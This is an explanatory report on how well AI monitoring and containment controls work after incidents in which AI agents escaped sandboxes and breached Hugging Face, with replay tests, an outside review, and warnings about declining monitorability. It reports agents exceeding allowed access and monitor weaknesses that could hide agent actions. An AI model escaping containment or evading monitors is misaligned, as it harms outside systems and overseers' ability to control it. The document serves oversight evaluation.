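A test of a control is stronger evidence that it works than an announcement that it exists. In its October update, AISI reports that it has made the three changes it promised. That is enough to show that AISI kept its word, but it would take an experiment to show that the new monitoring would catch an agent like the one in July, such as planting out-of-scope actions in old transcripts and counting how many the monitor blocks.

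Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations and found no model that had broken through its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. These findings are mildly reassuring about the old sandboxes but do not measure how well the new classifier works.

In the most direct published test, OpenAI replayed the activity from the Hugging Face attack with its expanded monitoring switched on, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

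The margin is large enough that even a slow response could have prevented the breach. But OpenAI built the expanded system after studying this attack, so this is the attack it is most likely to detect. The replay also ends with an alert, but in June the alert worked and another part of the process failed.

A case from September partly answers both objections. A configuration mistake let a model in training reach the live internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. This was a new event, and the response took about 18 minutes instead of days. However, it is a single case reported by the company that owned the system, and it shows that the network boundary failed again two months after the July attack.

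METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its monitoring system. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, so their findings may not apply to the expanded version. The findings still show why a company's own tests are not enough, since a replay can't reveal actions that the monitor never receives.

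OpenAI received a 61-page report from the review, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture for outside evaluation, will pay it directly, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that people in this role should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

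Monitoring may also become less effective as models change. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. AISI has tracked the properties that make agents possible to monitor, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. For instance, a monitor that relies on a model writing out its plans will miss more if the model writes out less. A tester should therefore retest the monitor with each new model, as with the network.

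Similarly, OpenAI no longer relies on sandboxing alone to contain its most capable models. Teams of its strongest models now continuously try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The most informative results would be how often they succeed and whether that rate falls after each repair.
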